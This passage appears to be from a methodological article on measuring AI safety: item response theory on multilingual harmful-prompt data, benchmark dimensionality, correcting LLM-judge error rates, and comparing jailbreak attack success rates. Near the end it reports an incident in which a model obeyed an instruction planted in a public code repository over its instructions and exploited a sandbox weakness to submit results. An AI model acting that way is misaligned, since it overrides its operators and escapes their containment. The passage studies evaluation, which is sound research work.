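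Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the translations. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. However, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, so bad translations account for some of the largest gaps but not most of the smaller ones.

One faulty item, the hot-wiring prompt, also distorts a finding about categories. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps are concentrated in physical crimes, with theft at the top. Theft has 18 entries among the 100 largest gaps, with an average τ of 4.0, but at least eight of them are the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. The other theft entries average about 2, roughly the same as discrimination, which the paper describes as an abstract harm with smaller gaps.

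Items with fixed correct answers also change in translation. Dhar and colleagues tested about 100 small models on translated capability benchmarks and found significant DIF relative to English in 48% of school mathematics problems and 32% of multiple-choice knowledge questions. An item's discrimination was also much less stable across languages than its difficulty. On the mathematics problems, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.19 for discrimination and 0.53 for difficulty. The safety formula gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language, so if safety prompts behave like the mathematics problems, τ partly reflects changes in discrimination.

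### One dimension or three?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, which seems to contradict the HarmBench audit. In a third study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues find three abilities across eight benchmarks.

| Study | Items | Models in the analysis | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 315 harmful prompts in ten languages | 61 configurations of 16 models | The first eigenvalue is 7.4 times the second |
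| Stewart and colleagues | 398 HarmBench requests | 81 | Three dimensions predict hidden results better than one |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Eight benchmarks with 5,067 items | 134 of the 192 collected | One factor explains 47% of the variance, three explain 77% |

An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation between models one underlying pattern accounts for. Zhang and colleagues accept a single dimension if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. Passing this test doesn't rule out separate but correlated dimensions like HarmBench's. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. If each governed half of the items, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second would be (1 + 0.785) / (1 − 0.785), or 8.3, ignoring noise. HarmBench's three response types together would give a ratio of about 4. Both cases would count as one-dimensional,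 even though separating the abilities improves prediction.

In both studies, the kind of harm a request involves predicts little about which models will refuse it, except for copyright. After Zhang and colleagues fitted one dimension to MultiJail, the residuals correlated at only 0.027 between prompts in the same category, compared with 0.004 between prompts in different categories.

They also cite research that traces a model's refusals to a single internal direction. This is weaker support because it concerns how one model works, not how models differ. Models could all refuse through the same kind of mechanism and still differ in which requests they refuse.

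The choice of items probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. MultiJail consists of harmful prompts and has no copyright category. The eight benchmarks also test truthfulness and needless refusal, which give models more ways to differ. Needless refusal did not form a separate dimension, because models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also refused more harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are therefore opposite ends of one scale, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness.

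The other two factors are harder to interpret. HarmBench, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer all test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet each falls under a different factor.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
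| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

The factors match the scoring methods exactly, so "contextual harm" may partly measure which phrases models use when they refuse. Scoring all eight sets of stored answers with the same judge would test this.

The choice of models could matter too. In the multilingual study, Grok configurations gave unsafe answers up to 28% of the time, while no other company's configurations exceeded 12%. A large gap between one family and the rest can by itself produce a dominant first dimension. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example from capability benchmarks, where the suggested number of factors rose from five to six after the analysis removed the effect of model size.

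The studies also used different criteria for safety. Zhang and colleagues counted a partial answer as safe if it contained nothing a user could act on, whereas the HarmBench audit required a perfect rating from both judges. If models give partial answers mainly to contextual and copyright requests, the audit's stricter rule would make those items look more distinctive. Repeating the audit with a lower threshold would be easy, since the ratings already exist.

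Repeated sampling is a less likely explanation. In a simulation with one true dimension, Zhang and colleagues found that the first component captured 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. But random noise spreads over many small components and doesn't help predict hidden results, so it can't explain the better predictions in the HarmBench audit. It also doesn't easily explain the three factors, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based each ability on at least 200 items.

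Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot decide whether two or three factors best describe the eight benchmarks, but every method they tried rejected a single factor. One criterion for choosing the number of factors favours three and another favours two. When they analysed individual items instead of benchmark abilities, the standard penalty for complexity also favoured two.

### Few models, many relatives

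IRT usually relies on data from thousands of people answering far fewer questions. Here there are far more items than models, which makes estimates for individual items unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves and picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 76%.

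The models are also related. The 11 Anthropic models in the HarmBench audit include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. An unusual mistake shared by models with common training data can look like several independent pieces of evidence for DIF. The 61 multilingual configurations amount to roughly 16 models from five companies. When Zhang and colleagues held out all of one company's models and tried to predict their answers, a simple table of average results for each prompt and language did better than IRT.

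Testing more models would not fully solve this, because nobody has defined the population they should represent. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few originals. A sample from that whole list could give different item difficulties than a sample of the most used products, and possibly a different number of dimensions.

Even a well-estimated gap doesn't show what caused it. Judges disagreed about 17.7% of responses to the prompts with the 100 largest gaps in either direction, compared with 9.8% of the others, so grading probably contributes to some of the large gaps. Native speakers also reviewed 30 prompts that had large gaps despite perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual difference in 12 but not in the other 18. One of the 12, for example, asked for somebody's US Social Security number, which has no direct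 equivalent in some countries.

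## What unstable labels allow one to infer

How stable a label must be depends on the conclusion an evaluator wants to draw. A privacy label that changes for one response in ten may be stable enough to distinguish a model that often violates privacy from one that rarely does, but too unstable to explain a single failure.

| Use of the label | Stability it needs |
|---|---|
| Estimating a rate | The grader's error rates are the same on the human-checked sample as on the full set |
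| Comparing models | Both scores count the same thing, and the evaluator knows the grader's error rates for each model or has shown that they are equal |
| Tracking change over time | Items, wrapper, codebook and grader stay fixed, or the evaluator can measure the effect of each change |
| Naming the cause of a failure | The label is right for the individual response, and the boundaries between causes are stable |

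### From the true rate to the observed rate

Suppose a share θ of a model's responses is truly unsafe, in the sense that careful adjudication would label them so. A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of those responses that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. The judge therefore flags Se × θ of the responses correctly and (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ) of them wrongly, and the observed unsafe rate is

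p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

The table applies this to two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Correct flags | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| False flags | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Observed unsafe rate | 10.8% | 18.0% |

False flags account for the whole gap between the two models.

An imperfect judge can overstate the failures of a safe model and understate those of a dangerous one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. This threshold is 17% with model A's error rates and 50% with model B's.

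Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For model A this is 0.088 / 0.88, and for model B 0.08 / 0.80. Both equal 10%.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate Se and Sp from a calibration sample, a set of responses that both people and the judge have labeled. Those estimates have sampling errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

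[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of responses the judge has labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and unsafe responses in the calibration sample. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 responses from each model, and people check 100 harmless and 100 unsafe ones from each. The 95% interval is then about 6% to 14% for model A and 3% to 17% for model B. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 16% to 20% for model B, which excludes the true rate.

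About four-fifths of model B's variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most of its responses are harmless. Having people check 180 harmless and 20 unsafe responses instead would take the same amount of work and narrow the interval to about 4% to 16%.

### When the correction fails

Statisticians call the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmless and unsafe responses equally often. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, so J is above zero.

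The correction is also fragile when violations are rare. If 0.1% of responses are violations and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the observed rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A small error in estimating specificity then distorts the corrected rate more than a large error in estimating sensitivity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that the judge may make more errors on high-risk material. Error rates measured on a convenience sample of easy cases would then give the wrong correction.

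The formula sometimes gives a negative rate, which is impossible. With model A's error rates, an observed rate of 1.5% gives a corrected rate of −0.6%, because the judge should wrongly flag more than 1.5% of responses even if none were unsafe. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers were similar, sets negative results to zero. Such a zero means only that the rate is too low for the judge to measure.

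When a judge flags nothing, there is no flagged rate to correct for the cases it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this result for one batch of conversations with transaction agents, and concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity can still set an upper limit on the true rate. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 flags none of 100 responses, its underlying flagged rate could be as high as 3%, so the true rate could be as high as 15%.

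### Reporting bounds

An evaluator who can't determine the judge's error rates can honestly report only a range. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, recommends this approach, called partial identification, for classifiers that may be too weak for the correction.

Suppose the evidence shows only that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.95 for both models, and that it wrongly flags 1% to 4% of model A's harmless responses and 5% to 15% of model B's. For each model, assuming the lowest sensitivity and the lowest false-flag rate gives the highest possible true rate of harmful responses, and assuming the highest of both gives the lowest.

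| | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (observed 10.8%) | (0.108 − 0.04) / (0.95 − 0.04) = 7.5% | (0.108 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 12.4% |
| Model B (observed 18%) | (0.18 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 3.8% | (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 17.3% |

The ranges overlap, so the results don't show which model is safer. Sampling error would widen both.

### More than one defensible answer

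These calculations assume that each response has one true label, but some responses have more than one defensible rating. Most rating tasks require raters to pick one, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proves that such forced choices lose information about these responses unless the instructions specify how to choose.

| Share of raters | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
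| Accept only "violation" | 50% | 0% |
| Accept only "no violation" | 50% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 100% |
| Choose "violation" when forced | 50% | 50% |

The raters disagree about which label fits item 1. They all agree that both labels are reasonable for item 2, and each picks one at random. The forced choices are the same for both items, so no later analysis can tell the two items apart.

The paper proposes letting raters select every label they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with instructions for using it. The evaluator can then report both a lenient and a strict violation rate. If raters accept only "violation" for 20 of 200 responses and both labels for another 12, the lenient rate is 10% and the strict rate is 16%. A team that filters content for children might use the strict rate, while one that worries about needless refusals might use the lenient rate.

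The choice of rating method can also change which judge looks best. When raters had to choose a single label for the toxicity of online comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first among eight judges and Mistral Small ranked second from last. When raters could accept several labels, Mistral Small ranked first. This reversal needs some caution because, in an early version of the analysis, the data contained only forced choices, and the team had to assume what share of the raters who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. Claude remained the best judge if that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small overtook it at 30%.

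### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues use attack success rates to explain what a comparison between scores requires. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. They treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the population of requests, the criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. A comparison between rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure them accurately (measurement validity).

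One published comparison of two attacks lacks coherence because it measured success differently for each. It reported success rates of 89% and 31% on a Llama 2 model. For the first attack, the judge scored the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while for the second it scored the only response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would include at least one success 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at high randomness and with no attack, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

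Validity can fail because of the requests or the judge. One set of supposedly harmful prompts includes a question about using adult dating apps, and answering it honestly would not violate policy. A judge's errors can distort a comparison between two models even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In one paper's example, both models are truly unsafe 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed unsafe rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. Evaluators therefore need to report the judge's false positive and false negative rates separately for each model.

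In another case, the choice of judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. The measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language model as the judge.

### One calibration sample for two models

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse the estimates. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the mix of safe and unsafe responses changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but these rates often differ between models. If the evaluator corrects model B's 18% with the specificity measured on model A, the result is 18.2% (0.16 / 0.88), and the false gap between the models grows from 7.2 to 8.2 points.

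The damage is greater with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated advantage of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
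| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. PPI++ starts with human labels on a sample of each model's own answers and adjusts the resulting estimate using the judge's verdicts on the rest. It relies less on the judge as J falls, so it has no small denominator to magnify errors. Here it favoured the right model but overstated the difference between the two.

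Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two values, and weakening the claim if J is low or the difference is large. Passing this check is not enough for close comparisons. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and the data were consistent with no difference in J, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

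### What a coarse comparison can survive

Chouldechova and colleagues treat coherence as necessary and the two conditions together as sufficient, so some comparisons may still be valid with an imperfect judge. If the error rates are the same for both models, the false flags largely cancel, and the observed gap is J times the true gap. *Beyond survivorship bias* notes that, for its own classifier, the difference shrinks but keeps its direction. With a J of 0.65, two models that are unsafe 5% and 45% of the time would appear to differ by 26 percentage points instead of 40.

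A large gap can also show a real difference in safety when the judge's error rates differ between models. For two equally safe models, the false gap is a weighted average of the difference in sensitivity and the difference in false-flag rates, with weights θ and 1 − θ. If neither difference exceeds ten points, the judge's errors can't create a gap of more than ten points. An observed gap of 30 points then means that one model is less safe by the judge's criterion, even if many individual labels are wrong. The 7.2-point gap between models A and B is too small to support that conclusion.

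### Tracking a change

Suppose model B's true unsafe rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the observed rate falls from 18% to 14%. The direction is right, but the observed rate falls by less than a quarter while the true rate halves, because the judge still wrongly flags some safe responses. A trend can be informative even if every figure in it is too high, unlike a comparison of levels.

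If the model stays the same but a new judge has a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.90, the observed rate falls from 18% to 10.8%. This drop is larger than the one observed when the model really improved. An evaluator who wants to report a trend therefore needs anchors that can detect a change of a few points in the false-flag rate, and double-coded responses after any codebook revision.

### Explaining one failure

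The correction recovers a rate but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Of the responses the judge flags, 83% are truly unsafe for model A (9 / 10.8) and 50% for model B (9 / 18). Someone who reads model B's flagged responses to find out why it fails will therefore find that half are harmless, and may invent a cause for failures that never happened.

Even a correct "unsafe" label does not identify the cause of the behavior. Reynolds discusses an incident, reported by OpenAI in 2026, in which a model was instructed to post its results only to Slack but followed an instruction in a public code repository to submit them there. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it was running) and submitted the results. Observers can agree on these facts without knowing how the model understood the competing instructions. The evidence-strength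 field in Reynolds's planned codebook therefore ranges from "demonstrated" to "underdetermined".

Agreement about causes can also be misleading. In his pilot, the first LLM judge matched his explanation for six of 18 failures. Two of those matches were on the item about "the previous instruction", whose label he no longer considers well supported. Without that item's three responses, the judge matched his explanation for four of 15.

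### Stable labels that measure the wrong thing

A judge can be as repeatable as the "hibiscus" rule and still miss violations. Suppose half of a model's privacy violations take the form "it's in the fourth row of your list", and the judge always labels them harmless. Rewording the judge's prompt changes none of these labels, so the flip rate is zero, but the measured violation rate is half the true rate. If a developer then trained the model to give every answer in that form, the model would get a perfect score.

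Reynolds also points out that stability doesn't show that a category measures a single attribute or that any particular score is a sensible cutoff.

### Pass/fail thresholds for stability

One could call a category stable if fewer than 5% of its labels change. Reynolds adopted rules of this general kind for a planned study of whether models respond to changes in who has authority. At least three of the four tests in each group had to show an effect whose 95% interval lay entirely above 0.20. He withdrew the rules before collecting any data, for two reasons.

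Accepting an estimate only when its confidence interval lies above a threshold selects inflated estimates. Suppose the true effect is 0.30 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. A 95% interval lies above 0.20 only if the estimate exceeds about 0.40, which happens 17% of the time. The estimates that pass average 0.45, which is 50% above the true effect. With a threshold of zero, they would average 0.33, so the stricter threshold produces more inflation.

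The other concerns the baseline, which allows for irrelevant changes such as rewording. The original plan subtracted the largest shift that any of these changes produced, but the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If four rewordings have no real effect and each measured shift has a standard error of five points, the largest will average about seven points in size. Subtracting it could hide a real effect. Reynolds now subtracts the mean shift. Evaluators who do the same should average the signed shifts, because the average size of those four shifts, ignoring sign, would still be about four points.

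A threshold for the flip rate has the opposite problem, because it selects categories that look more stable than they are. If a revision changes 10% of all the labels in a category, a sample of 40 responses will show a flip rate of 5% or less about 22% of the time.

Reynolds still uses his numbers to guide sample size. He plans to report one pooled estimate with its interval, and to base decisions on the stated consequences of being wrong. A threshold can still be useful, because a team must eventually decide whether to use a judge, and fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder to excuse a result that misses it. The inflation is harmful when the team reports only the estimates that pass, so it should publish all of them.

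### One score or several figures

A single score is useful to people who have one decision to make. It is easy to track, averages out some noise, and stops a developer from advertising only the best of several figures. If the weights are public and fixed in advance, readers can debate them.

The main objection is that the weights are often unstated. Reynolds notes that combining needless refusals with harmful answers requires assumptions about how bad each is and what proportion of requests are harmful. For example, a cautious model might refuse 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while a permissive model might refuse 80% and 2%.

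| Share of correct decisions | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of requests harmless | 84% | 94% |
| Three-quarters of requests harmful | 91% | 85% |

Neither model changes, but the order reverses. The Policy Invariance Score depended on its mix of cases in a similar way.

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks in their review rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. They suggest calling these proportions "empirical rates" instead of probabilities, and multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of self-harm requests and 85% of sexual ones. By their formula, it would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110, a difference that an average refusal rate would hide. The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual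 content, which doesn't follow from the formula.

There is more reason to report separate figures while labels are unstable, because a reader can't tell from an average which part of it changed. A generalizability coefficient that could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88 is also weak evidence that a summary ranking would hold elsewhere. An evaluator who needs a summary for a particular decision can still add one, with its weights, below the separate figures.

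The form below combines Fiedler's checklist with the instability measures and separates the four claims that a label can conceal. The example continues the comparison of models A and B, using invented stability figures.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The intended use, the construct and the population of requests | Whether A or B discloses private details more often when club members make requests |
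| Reference | The right answer for each item and wrapper, and who decided it | Three reviewers, before any model ran |
| Procedure | Items, attempts per item, and versions of the wrapper, codebook and judge | 1,000 unrelated requests, one attempt each, codebook 3 |
| Observed rates | Counts for each model, with unresolved responses separate | A: 108 of 1,000; B: 180 of 1,000; none unresolved |
| Judge errors | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, with the number of human labels | A: 90/100 and 98/100; B: 90/100 and 90/100 |
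| Corrected rates | Estimates with intervals, or bounds | A: 10% (6% to 14%); B: 10% (3% to 17%) |
| Excess flip rates | One figure for each change, after subtracting reruns | Item wording: 3 points; wrapper: 2; judge's prompt: 4 |
| Taxonomy drift | Changed labels in each category, and what the revision was meant to do | Codebook 2 to 3, a clarification: 4 of 100 privacy labels |
| Validity | Evidence other than stability that the category measures the construct | Expert review of the definition; no second benchmark yet |
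| Conclusion | The strongest claim that the entries above support | Difference of 0 points (−8 to +8), so no evidence that either model is safer |
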